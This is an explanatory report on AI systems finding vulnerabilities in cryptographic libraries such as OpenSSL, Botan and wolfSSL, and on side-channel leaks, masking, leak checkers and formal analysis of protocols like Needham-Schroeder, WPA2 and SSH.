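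### Twelve flaws in one OpenSSL release

The security company AISLE started running its AI analyzer on OpenSSL in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. That autumn, AISLE (2025) announced that it had found three of the four flaws OpenSSL had catalogued so far that year. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL fixed twelve more, all of which AISLE had reported. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE's claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 catalogue numbers.

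AISLE sells this service and so has an incentive to publicize the number, but OpenSSL's credits support it. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) names AISLE's researchers as the finders and credits them with writing or co-writing at least five of the fixes. Someone at another company, Metadust, independently reported one of the flaws about a month after AISLE did.

OpenSSL rated one of the twelve flaws High, one Moderate and ten Low. The High flaw was in code that reads encrypted messages in a format used for secure email. The code copied a value into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fit. This happened before the code authenticated the message, so an attacker needed no key to cause a crash or possibly take control of the machine. AISLE reported the flaw on December 14, about six weeks before the fix. The Moderate flaw was also a memory error, in code for files that usually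 hold a user's own private keys and that people seldom accept from strangers.

Only two of the twelve were failures of cryptographic protection, and both were rated Low. In one, a command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of larger files when using certain algorithms, including ML-DSA, and reported success. In the other, a rarely used encryption mode could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted if a program used OpenSSL's low-level functions directly. TLS doesn't use that mode. The other ten were memory errors, crashes or excessive memory use. None of the twelve affected the FIPS module, the separately certified part of OpenSSL that contains the algorithms approved for American government use.

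Infosecurity Magazine reported that some of the flaws dated back to 1998. The two most serious, rated High and Moderate, were newer. Neither was present in OpenSSL 1.1.1, so they entered the code with version 3.0 in 2021 or later. This suggests that decades of review had removed the dangerous mistakes from the old code and left the minor ones, though a flaw that OpenSSL fixed eight months later makes that less likely.

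### A certificate check that skipped the signature

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, including some that could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. They gave almost no details because most of the flaws had not been fixed. They mentioned a critical certificate flaw that had become public that morning but did not name the library. It was probably Botan, a C++ library. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), a public database entry on the Botan flaw, appeared the same day, and Anthropic later listed the flaw on the dashboard where it tracks its models' findings.

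A website's certificate contains the site's name and public key, and a certification authority signs it. Every program that checks certificates keeps a list of root certificates, which belong to the authorities it trusts. To check a site, the program follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate to one of these roots and verifies each signature. It doesn't check who signed the root, because the root is already on the list.

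Despite its name, Botan's `certificate_known` function only checked whether some certificate on its list of trusted certificates had the same name as the one being checked and, where one was set, the same key identifier. Botan 3.11.0 added code for following the certificate chain that assumed a match meant the two certificates were identical, even though anyone can write any name into a certificate. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), Botan therefore immediately accepted a site's certificate as a trusted root if it carried a real root's name. Version 3.11.1 fixed the flaw, which OSV lists with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

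Forging an authority's signature on the curve P-256 would take about 2^128 operations. An attacker exploiting the Botan flaw didn't need to forge one, because the program accepted the certificate before it reached the signature check. The old function worked as intended, but the new code was correct only if that function did what its name implied. A reader had to compare the two to notice the problem. A fuzzer would have recorded only that the program accepted a certificate and kept running.

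### Logic errors in wolfSSL

The most serious published flaw of this kind was in wolfSSL, a small library used in cars, industrial equipment and home devices. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* reported that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found it with Mythos Preview. wolfSSL checked a certificate's signature without checking that the signed hash was long enough, and a short hash gives a forger fewer bits to match. The flaw affected several signature algorithms, from elliptic-curve schemes to ML-DSA.

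wolfSSL rated the flaw Critical and recorded a fix within a day of the report, which it released on April 8, 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) lists every release from 3.12.0 onward as affected, so the flaw had existed since 2017. As of April 21 the American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used it, according to GCVE (2026).

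Another flaw in the same release shows how a bug can undo the protection of a long key. AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting with AES, attaches a 16-byte tag to each message so that the recipient can detect changes. In its code for one message format, wolfSSL accepted shorter tags, down to a single byte. This raised the chance that an altered message would pass the check from one in 2^128 to one in 256, even though the AES key's length had not changed.

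wolfSSL fixed 22 flaws in this release. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, a message to a security mailing list, reproduced most of the list with its credits. Together with wolfSSL's own page, it credits nine of the flaws to Carlini or to Calif.io, a security firm that worked with Claude. Eight of those nine were High or Critical, and seven were errors in cryptographic logic: wolfSSL accepted something it should have rejected or used an algorithm in an unsafe way. Of the 13 flaws credited to other people, only two were of that kind, and the rest were mostly memory errors.

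The comparison is imperfect because the other finders may also have used AI. wolfSSL's developers wrote that they had received "many quality AI-assisted vulnerability reports" for this release and thanked several teams besides Anthropic. Still, the difference is what one would expect if language models can find the logic errors that fuzzers miss.

### Findings in other libraries

OpenSSL issued another set of fixes on April 7, 2026. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one Low-severity flaw jointly to AISLE and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4* credits another to AISLE. A memory error in the code that verifies signed email followed in June. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45447* rates it High because a specially prepared message might let an attacker run code on the recipient's computer. Anthropic's dashboard also lists that flaw.

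As of November 2, the dashboard listed 18 flaws in six cryptographic libraries, with 13 in wolfSSL and one each in OpenSSL, Botan, Mozilla's NSS, libgcrypt and libssh2. The flaw in libgcrypt, which the email encryption program GnuPG uses, was in newly added code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Adding that protection could therefore have made a program easier to attack.

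Eight of the 18 were errors of cryptographic logic, all in wolfSSL or Botan. The published flaws in the other four libraries were all memory errors. Those libraries may have fewer logic errors, or Anthropic may have found some that it cannot yet describe. Anthropic withholds details until the time allowed for a fix has passed, so the public list reflects which flaws were fixed or reached their deadline first more than it reflects where the flaws are.

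### False reports and the work of checking

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check its models' findings. By November 2 they had reviewed 6,376 findings in all kinds of software and judged 94.2 percent of them to be real. That figure includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix, so it is not the share of reports that were useful. It also covers only findings that had passed the model's own filter, and the rate for cryptographic libraries alone could be different.

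The models were less reliable at judging which bugs were the worst. Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88 percent of 1,868 findings. But the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, and lowered most of the rest to high. Anthropic attributes the lower ratings to the firms' knowledge of each project's own rules, which Claude lacks. A maintainer who reads only the reports that an AI system marks critical would still read many about less severe bugs.

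Maintainers have had very different experiences of these reports. According to TechRadar, AISLE received praise for the high quality of its OpenSSL reports. heise online's *OpenSSL* contrasted this with curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its rewards for bug reports after receiving too many worthless ones written by AI. The difference depends largely on whether the person reporting a bug confirms it and proposes a fix, which saves the maintainer work, or forwards a chatbot's output for the maintainer to check.

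Anthropic is now closer to the second case than it was in April. Of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November, it sent 3,225 to maintainers without the outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. It warns that these may include false reports. Even the real bugs take time to fix, and a backlog has built up.

### Are the old libraries running out of bugs?

If a library contained a fixed number of bugs, each careful search would leave fewer for the next one to find. The table shows the number of bugs that two libraries listed for successive releases. "Cryptographic flaws" are timing leaks and failures to encrypt, verify or reject something properly. The rest are memory errors, crashes and ways to exhaust a computer's resources.

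| Release | Flaws fixed | High or Critical | Cryptographic flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, January 27, 2026 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenSSL, September 29, 2026 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenSSL, November 10 and 17, 2026 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| wolfSSL 5.9.1, April 8, 2026 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| wolfSSL 5.9.2, the next release | 31 | 6 | 24 |

The number of reported flaws has not fallen in either library. wolfSSL fixed 15 flaws in release 5.9.0, then 22 and 31 in the next two. OpenSSL published at least 39 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, compared with an average of about 14 a year from 2010 to 2020, based on the 153 that Blessing and colleagues collected. The January release included all of AISLE's remaining findings, yet OpenSSL credited AISLE with new ones ten weeks later.

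wolfSSL 5.9.1 also allows a rough version of a test that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and then see how many in a second catch have marks. Anthropic's dashboard lists 11 of the 22 flaws in that release. wolfSSL credited five to a group at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, and two of those five are also among Anthropic's 11. If both groups had drawn at random from the same pool, the pool would have held about 11 × 5 / 2, or roughly 28 flaws. The two releases together fixed 53. The estimate was far too low, probably because some bugs are much easier to find than others and the two groups tended to find the same easy ones. Overlapping reports are therefore poor evidence that a library is nearly clean.

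The number of High and Critical flaws in wolfSSL fell from 11 to six between the two releases, which is a little more encouraging. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, though, and the six included several more ways to get a false certificate accepted. Another of the six was in a fast version of ML-KEM. To resist tampering, ML-KEM requires the recipient to recompute an encrypted message and compare it with the one received, but wolfSSL compared only part of it. Someone showed that an attacker could use this flaw to recover the private key, even though the lattice problem behind ML-KEM was as hard as before. wolfSSL doesn't name most of the finders for this release, so outsiders can't tell how many of its flaws AI found.

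Serious flaws kept appearing in OpenSSL, with one rated High in each of January, June and September. Like Heartbleed, the September flaw could send parts of a computer's private memory to whoever was at the other end of a connection, but only in DTLS, a version of TLS for applications such as video calls. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* traces the flaw back at least to version 1.0.2, which came out in 2015. It had therefore survived a decade of human review and whatever searches AISLE and Anthropic had made before September. OpenSSL credits the discovery to Laurent Gaffie, a security researcher, and does not record whether he used AI.

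Some of the bugs are recent. Of the 21 flaws that OpenSSL published between September and mid-November, eight were in its code for QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic that it has supported only since 2023. One of the certificate flaws in wolfSSL 5.9.2 dated from three releases earlier, and another flaw came from an incomplete fix in 5.9.1. Careful construction does not entirely prevent new bugs. Symbolic Software (2026) counted sixteen across the libraries of Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. As long as developers keep adding algorithms and protocols, they can introduce bugs as quickly as AI removes old ones.

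The totals also depend on how hard people look and what they count as a vulnerability. Solar Designer pointed out that wolfSSL 5.9.1 contained many other changes that might matter for security but had no catalogue number. The people who found OpenSSL's flaws in the autumn came from universities, a French government agency and several companies. AISLE, which had found every flaw in January, shared credit for just one of the 21. More people were searching, perhaps with better tools, so the count could rise even if fewer bugs remained. A better test would run the same AI system on the same version of a library many times and see whether it stops finding new bugs. Until someone publishes such a test, the safest conclusion is that minor flaws are still plentiful and that even the most heavily reviewed library can contain a serious one.

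## Side channels

A cryptographic program can give the right answer every time and still reveal its key through a side channel, because the time and electricity it uses can depend on the key. A tester who checks only the program's answers will miss this leak.

Suppose a password has eight lowercase letters, and a program compares each guess with it one letter at a time, stopping at the first wrong letter. The program correctly accepts the right password and rejects all others. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, because it also checks the second. An attacker who can measure the difference tries up to 26 first letters, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the next position. This reduces the search from 26^8, about 209 billion guesses, to at most 26 × 8 = 208. Real measurements are noisy, but even timing each guess a thousand times takes only 208,000 attempts.

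The remedy is to compare all eight letters before answering. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) cites the theft of passwords from TENEX, a 1970s operating system, as an early timing attack. Yet stopping early while checking a message's authentication tag is still the most common timing bug in real code, according to *Constant-Time Analysis*, a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits to its leak checker.

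Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that carefully timing the operations of RSA and other public-key systems could reveal their secret keys, as *DALC-CT* (2026) recounts. He warned about program branches, memory access, compilers (which translate source code into processor instructions), and instructions such as division that take longer for some numbers. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions also vary with the data it handles, though measuring them usually requires a sensor close to the device.

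### Constant-time code and what undoes it

The main defense in software is constant-time code. Despite the name, its total running time may still vary. The usual rule is that a secret must never determine which instructions the program runs or which memory addresses it reads. Addresses matter because a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and another program on the same machine can often use its own delays to work out which parts of the cache the first one used.

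*Minerva* (Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2019) reported that a family of smart cards and five software libraries broke this rule when making elliptic-curve signatures. Each signature requires a fresh secret random number, and the time to sign revealed roughly how long that number was. One signature reveals very little, but the researchers computed the private key of a card that used P-256 from 2,100 signatures, in about 30 minutes with an ordinary laptop and card reader. The curve's 128-bit security level gave no protection against this attack. The researchers found no leak in nine other libraries, including OpenSSL, but they had not tested every configuration.

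With KyberSlash, the programmers had followed the rule, but the compiler produced code whose running time depended on secrets. Kyber is the key-exchange scheme that became ML-KEM, and its official code divided numbers derived from secrets by 3,329. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, which takes the same time for every input on most processors. But when programmers set gcc, a common compiler, to produce the smallest possible program, as makers of small devices often do, it generally keeps the division. Bernstein and colleagues recovered the key in all ten trials on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap small computer, within two to four hours, and in all ten trials on a microcontroller within four minutes.

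The first repair was incomplete. The maintainers changed one division on December 1, 2023, without announcing it as a security fix, according to Miggo's *GHSA-rc4p-p3j9-6577*. On December 30, Ravi (2023) reported in *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* that several patched versions still contained a second division. Even a careful fix may fail, depending on the compiler. Trail of Bits tested similar code, rewritten so that the compiler could avoid division, and found that gcc still produced a division for RISC-V at every optimization level. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, a command that tells the compiler to choose between two values without a branch and not to alter that code.

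GoFetch, an attack that researchers disclosed in March 2024, works against code that remains constant-time after compilation. To save time, Apple's M-series processors load data before a program needs it. One component scans memory for values that resemble addresses and fetches the data at those addresses. The processor's memory accesses can therefore depend on a secret even when the program's own accesses do not. *GoFetch* reports recovering keys from OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the Go language's RSA code, and implementations of Kyber and Dilithium (the basis of ML-DSA). The researchers carried out the full attacks on the M1 and saw similar behavior in the M2 and M3.

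The proper scope of "constant time" is also disputed. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the definitions in use and looked for gaps between what they protect and what specifications assume. He found a leak in how programs load private keys, before the signing or decryption code starts, and confirmed it in both OpenSSL and BoringSSL. The signal was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL, whose developers promise protection against a wider range of attackers.

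### How close the attacker must be

A leak that anyone can measure over the internet endangers every server with the flaw. If the attacker must hold the device, they have to steal or borrow each device whose key they want. Most published attacks fall between these two cases.

| Leak | What it affects | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash | Several versions of Kyber, including the official code | Sending messages to the device and timing its responses, from the same machine or sometimes another one | Software updates |
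| Minerva | One family of smart cards and five libraries | Timing hundreds or thousands of signatures, normally from nearby | Updates for some libraries; card owners probably cannot fix theirs |
| GoFetch | Cryptographic software on Apple's M1, M2 and M3 | Running an ordinary program on the same machine | A processor setting on the M3; changes to software |
| EUCLEAK | Security chips with Infineon's cryptographic library, including those in older YubiKeys | A few minutes with the device and electromagnetic measuring equipment | New firmware or a new device |

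Network delays can hide timing differences of a few billionths of a second. Jancar and colleagues answered "maybe" when asked whether Minerva worked remotely. Earlier researchers had carried out similar attacks between computers on the same network switch, but the Minerva group did not consider that truly remote. For KyberSlash, Bernstein and colleagues timed a microcontroller from a separate machine connected by a serial cable. They count this as remote because the attacker runs no code on the victim's device, but the setup is very different from an attack across the internet.

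Ordinary web connections use a fresh Kyber key each time, which further protects them from KyberSlash because an attacker cannot collect thousands of measurements of the same key. GitLab's vulnerability database excludes single-use keys from its warning about one of the affected libraries. The risk is greater for keys that a device keeps for months or years.

The GoFetch attack needs only the permissions of a normal app, not physical access. Schneier on Security's *Hardware Vulnerability in Apple's M-Series Chips* adds that the attacking app and the cryptographic program must run on the same cluster of processor cores. The *GoFetch* paper reports that software could switch off the component the attack exploits on the M3. A setting discovered in April 2024 did the same for the M1 and M2, but macOS did not support it at the time.

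EUCLEAK is the clearest case of an attack that requires physical access to the device. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab used it to extract the private key from a YubiKey, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they log in. A thief with that key could make a working copy of the device. The flaw was in a library from Infineon, the company whose chips had produced the weak RSA keys in Estonia's identity cards. It went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level.

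The thief would also need expensive equipment and considerable skill, and might need the owner's user name and PIN. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives the flaw a severity of only 4.9 out of 10. Yubico had already replaced Infineon's library in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, but owners cannot install new firmware on an older key. NinjaLab still considered it safer to log in with an affected key than without one, since phishing is a much more common danger.

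Keeping attackers at a distance does not always protect against physical leaks. Many processors slow down when they use too much power, so differences in power use can cause differences in running time. An attacker may then be able to time a computation to get information that would otherwise require a power sensor.

### Masking

Constant-time code does not stop a chip's power use from varying with the data. The usual defense is masking. In the simplest version, the chip picks a random number r for each calculation and replaces a secret s with two shares, r and s XOR r, where XOR combines two numbers bit by bit. The chip calculates with the shares separately. Each share on its own is random and unrelated to s, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both to learn anything about the secret.

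Each added share makes the attack much harder. In an idealized case where noise forces the attacker to take 100 measurements of an unprotected chip, two shares raise the number to about 10,000 and three to about a million. The chip's work grows roughly with the square of the number of shares. Masking therefore gives the defender something like the benefit of a longer key, though longer keys themselves hardly help against side channels.

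That benefit depends on the shares staying separate and the measurements being noisy. Two shares that pass through the same part of a processor one after the other can produce a signal that depends on both and reveals the secret. A design that is correct in theory may therefore still leak on the actual chip. Engineers use simulators such as *aLEAKator* (2025) to check masked hardware and software for such problems, but Bernstein and colleagues note that researchers keep breaking protections against physical leaks.

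### Leak checkers and language models

Automated checkers can find many timing leaks without AI. Some analyze the code mathematically and can in principle prove that it obeys the constant-time rule. Others follow secret data through a running program, or work through its possible paths symbolically. Statistical checkers time the program on different secrets and test whether the running times differ. They can catch leaks caused by the processor, but they cannot identify the line responsible.

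Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, combined four timing-leak checkers to test 302 versions of 15 proposed post-quantum signature schemes. They reviewed some of the alerts by hand and reported the 26 most serious issues to the developers, who had fixed five as critical vulnerabilities by the time the study appeared. In a small sample the researchers checked, 67 percent of the alerts from TIMECOP, a fast checker, were false. BINSEC/REL2, a slower checker, gave no false alarms in that sample, but it explores only a limited number of paths and, in this study, tracked only one byte of each key.

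Language models can help sort such alerts. Trail of Bits has built a tool for Anthropic's Claude Code that does this in two steps. An ordinary script compiles a program and flags every suspicious instruction, including harmless ones, and the model then traces whether a secret reaches each one. For example, a division is harmless if it operates on the length of a message but not if it operates on part of a private key. The tool cannot detect cache leaks, and a clean result applies only to the compiler and settings tested.

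Trail of Bits' *Trophy case* credits this tool with finding a timing leak in a Rust version of ML-DSA. The code performed division on secret data, the same kind of mistake as KyberSlash. GCVE's *GHSA-HCP2-X6J4-29J7* (2026) dates the advisory to January 2026. RustSec rates the flaw's severity 6.4 out of 10 and lists the attack as difficult and possible only from a nearby network. The developers replaced the division with arithmetic that takes the same time for every input.

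AISLE found another leak, this one in OpenSSL's 64-bit ARM code for SM2, a Chinese elliptic-curve standard. According to AISLE's *CVE-2025-9231* (2025), OpenSSL thought an attacker might recover a private key by timing the code remotely, but only if someone had added SM2 support to TLS. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231* adds that this would take very precise measurements and a specialized setup. AISLE's Stanislav Fort reported the leak and helped write the fix.

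Automatic repair of side-channel leaks is older than language models. In *Eliminating Timing Side-Channel Leaks using Program Repair*, Wu and Schaumont (2018) described a program that rewrites code to remove timing leaks and guarantees that the new code still does the same job. They tested it on 19,708 lines of cryptographic code. *ZeroLeak* (2023) applied language models to the same task. A model's patch has no such guarantee, so someone has to test whether it works and whether it still leaks. For hardware, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes a system that predicts which parts of an unbuilt chip will leak and generates a masked design.

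Few error rates are available for language models on this task. Trail of Bits publishes small test cases, each pairing a real leak with a false alarm, but does not report how often the model judges real code correctly. It is unclear whether a model improves on TIMECOP's 67 percent or misses leaks that a person would notice.

### Machine learning as a measuring tool

Machine learning has a longer record in analyzing physical measurements. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks on power traces, which are recordings of a chip's power use over time. They train the network on traces from a device whose key they know, so that it learns which patterns go with which secret values, and then apply it to traces from a similar device with an unknown key. Older statistical methods do the same, but an expert usually has to line up the traces and select the informative moments. Neural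 networks can do much of this work, and some have succeeded against chips that mask secret values with random data and chips that vary their timing to confuse attackers. These attacks still require a device that leaks information and someone to record its power use.

Language models have begun to automate the laboratory work around side-channel measurements. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSCA (2023) as the first use of a language-model agent in physical side-channel analysis. AgentSCA writes measurement scripts from a description of the hardware and revises them based on the results.

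The best evidence that such agents can discover new side channels comes from outside cryptography. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models read documentation for Apple's iOS and suggest system information that an ordinary app could monitor to learn what a user was doing. Because models may invent features or propose impossible measurements, a second stage checked each idea against the documentation and tested it on a phone. The system found 39 previously unreported sources of information.

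An app combining such sources could identify which of 100 apps was in use with 98.1 percent accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7 percent accuracy. Without the sources known from earlier studies, accuracy was 95.0 percent for apps and 90.1 percent for websites. These leaks reveal a person's activity, not cryptographic keys. Xu and colleagues excluded power use, electromagnetic signals and direct observation of the processor.

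### Is AI finding side channels as fast as ordinary bugs?

The public evidence includes only two clear cases of AI finding a side channel in cryptographic code, the timing leaks in SM2 and ML-DSA, compared with dozens of ordinary bugs in the same kind of software. *Chai* (2026) alone reports more than 100 findings across 47 libraries that handle certificates and login tokens. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) lists seven bugs that AI found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library, and none is a side channel.

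Of the 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL by the end of January 2026, one was a timing leak. As a rough comparison, Blessing and colleagues had classified 19.4 percent of older flaws in cryptographic libraries as side channels. At that rate, 15 flaws would include about three side channels, but a random sample of 15 would contain one or none nearly a fifth of the time, so the shortfall could easily be luck.

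The count of side channels also depends on how people search and what gets recorded. *Chai* looks for cases where two libraries respond differently to the same input, so it would miss a library that responds correctly but leaks information through its response time. OpenSSL's security policy excludes attacks that require physical measurement or a program running on the same machine, so leaks of that kind may never get a CVE number from OpenSSL. AI could therefore be better at finding side channels than the public totals suggest.

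Axel Poschmann, an executive at the cryptography company PQShield, expects the difference to last. He argued in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that language models are strongest at connecting information across large amounts of code, whereas side-channel work depends on good measurements and statistics that specialists already use. He expects AI's advantage there to be "more incremental than transformational." PQShield has a commercial interest in specialist testing, but his argument is plausible for power and electromagnetic leaks. It is weaker for KyberSlash and the ML-DSA leak, where a model can find the suspicious division in the compiled code without measuring anything.

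## Flaws in protocols and in security proofs

A protocol can let an intruder in because of how its messages fit together, even if its algorithms are unbroken and the code running it has no bugs or timing leaks. Every program that follows the protocol correctly has the same flaw. Researchers have found such flaws in deployed protocols, including the public-key version of Kerberos, a common office login system, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh.

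### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity using public keys. Suppose Alice wants to talk to Bob. She encrypts a random number and her name with Bob's public key and sends him the result. Only Bob can decrypt it, so he shows who he is by encrypting her number and a random number of his own with Alice's public key and sending them back. Alice then shows who she is by returning Bob's number, encrypted with his public key.

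Gavin Lowe published an attack on this protocol in 1995. It works if Alice starts a conversation with Ivan, a dishonest user with his own legitimate key.

| Step | Who sends it | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, to Ivan | Alice's number and name | Ivan |
| 2 | Ivan, to Bob, posing as Alice | Alice's number and name | Bob |
| 3 | Bob, to "Alice", but Ivan intercepts it | Alice's number and Bob's number | Alice |
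| 4 | Ivan, to Alice | The message from step 3, unopened | Alice |
| 5 | Alice, to Ivan | Bob's number | Ivan |
| 6 | Ivan, to Bob, posing as Alice | Bob's number | Bob |

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, who never contacted him. Ivan couldn't read Bob's message in step 3, but Alice decrypted it for him because it looked like the reply she expected from Ivan. He didn't break any encryption, so a longer key would not have helped. Lowe fixed the protocol by having Bob include his own name in the step 3 message, so that Alice would see it had not come from Ivan and stop.

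*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) showed that a computer could find the attack. FDR is a program that explores the sequences of events a system allows. Lowe gave it a description of Alice, Bob and an intruder who could intercept, replay and forge messages, and FDR found a sequence in which Bob accepted a session that Alice had not started. It found no such sequence in the repaired protocol. This search covered only one run each by Alice and Bob, so Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small system FDR had searched.

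The protocol had gone unbroken for 17 years, and a published proof of its security was wrong. Researchers had already built several special-purpose tools for analyzing protocols before Lowe used FDR. Meadows's *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* compares Lowe's analysis with one by such a tool, the NRL Protocol Analyzer. Programs were therefore finding flaws in protocols decades before language models could.

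### Checking a protocol before its release

The best-known tools of this kind today are ProVerif and Tamarin. A user gives Tamarin a set of rules for what each participant does, equations that describe the cryptography (such as that decryption undoes encryption) and the properties the protocol should have. The tool adds an attacker who controls the network. A typical property is that the attacker never learns a secret:

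for all x and i: if Secret(x) happens at step i, there is no step j at which the attacker knows x.

When Tamarin finishes, it returns either a proof that the property holds or an attack that violates it, as *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains. The proof covers any number of participants, sessions and messages, according to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), so nobody has to supply Lowe's extra argument by hand. But no program can settle every such question, and Tamarin sometimes runs until the user stops it. ProVerif simplifies the protocol, so it gets an answer more often. Its proofs are valid, but some of the attacks it reports cannot happen in the original protocol.

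Both tools are symbolic, so they treat encryption as a sealed box that only the right key opens. Paulson (2022) explained in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that this is because no protocol could be secure if encryption failed, and the purpose is to find attacks that bypass it. A symbolic proof therefore does not show whether a real cipher is enough like a sealed box. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) answered that question for the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol by proving it secure with any encryption that meets the standard definitions.

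Tamarin's users have found flaws in important systems. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites weaknesses in 5G authentication that could let someone track subscribers, and weaknesses in contactless card payments that could let a buyer avoid proving that the card is theirs.

Those protocols were already finished, but researchers analyzed TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, while it was still being drafted. In 2016, Cas Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to check the tenth draft, which passed. They then checked a proposed addition that let a client prove its identity partway through a connection, and found that it allowed an attacker to impersonate a client when a connection resumed an earlier one. The client's signature did not cover enough of the previous messages to tie it to a single connection. The designers were already discussing a change that made the signature cover more,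 and the analysis showed that the change was necessary. The designers published the standard in August 2018.

This saved a lot of work, because correcting an error after a standard is published means updating every browser and server instead of editing a draft. But it missed at least one flaw, which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. When two devices share a key in advance and either one can start a connection, an attacker could trick one of them into connecting to itself. Earlier proofs had in effect assumed that a device with such a key always played the same role.

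### Wi-Fi and SSH

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, who had earlier attacked RC4 on the web, disclosed a flaw called KRACK in WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. A phone and a router exchange four messages to agree on a new key. They then encrypt each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which depends on the key and a packet counter. If the router doesn't receive the phone's last message, it sends the third one again. Many devices responded by installing the same key a second time and resetting the counter, so they used the same stream twice. If s is the stream, and p₁ and p₂ are two packets, anyone who records the encrypted versions can compute

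(p₁ XOR s) XOR (p₂ XOR s) = p₁ XOR p₂,

which no longer involves the key. An eavesdropper who can guess one packet then knows the other. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the phone's last message.

Other researchers had proved in 2005 that the exchange kept the key secret and confirmed both identities. Both properties still held during the attack, but the proof had not covered when a device should install the key or what would happen if it installed it twice. In 2020 Cremers and colleagues built a Tamarin model that included the counters and key installation, and proved that the repaired protocol resisted the attack.

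Terrapin is a similar failure in SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers. Each side counts the messages it sends and receives so that it can detect missing ones. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026) traces the attack to two design flaws. The server's signature covers only part of the opening exchange, so an attacker can insert an optional message that the client ignores but still counts. The counters also do not reset when encryption begins. An attacker who controls the connection can therefore insert one such message before encryption starts and delete one encrypted message afterwards. The client's count is then correct again, so the client does not detect the deletion.

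The attacker still cannot read the session. *Terrapin Attack* (2023) describes how the attacker can delete a message that negotiates optional features, some of which improve security. The researchers scanned the internet and found that more than 70 percent of SSH servers supported an affected encryption mode. SSH's counters had worked this way since the 2006 standard, but the attack is practical only with certain modes, including a popular one that developers added years later. Proofs about SSH's encrypted channel typically assume that both sides' counters agree at the start, and the attacker violates that assumption.

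A symbolic analyzer could have found either attack if its model had included the right details. People had to choose which details to include, and they left out the ones that seemed to be bookkeeping.

### What a security proof establishes

For an individual algorithm, cryptographers usually give a different sort of proof, called a reduction. They define what counts as breaking the scheme, for instance telling which of two messages someone encrypted. They then show how to turn any program that breaks the scheme into one that solves a hard problem, such as a problem about lattices. If nobody can solve that problem in reasonable time, nobody can break the scheme in that sense either.

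The conversion can be inefficient. Suppose the resulting program solves the problem only once for every 2^40 times that the original program would break the scheme. If the problem has a security level of 128 bits, the proof then guarantees only 88 bits for the scheme. The scheme may be stronger, but the proof does not show it.

*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that security definitions already cover AI, because they apply to every efficient attacker, however it works. On this view, AI threatens only the assumption that the underlying problem is hard. That is true if the security proof is correct, but proofs run to dozens of pages, few people check them closely, and some are wrong.

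The most embarrassing example is OCB2, a method, or mode, for using a block cipher such as AES to encrypt long messages and detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and the standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. In autumn 2018, three groups reported practical attacks, which they later combined in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019). The paper showed that an attacker could forge any message and, by interfering with traffic, recover the full text of encrypted ones. ISO then began to remove OCB2 from its standards.

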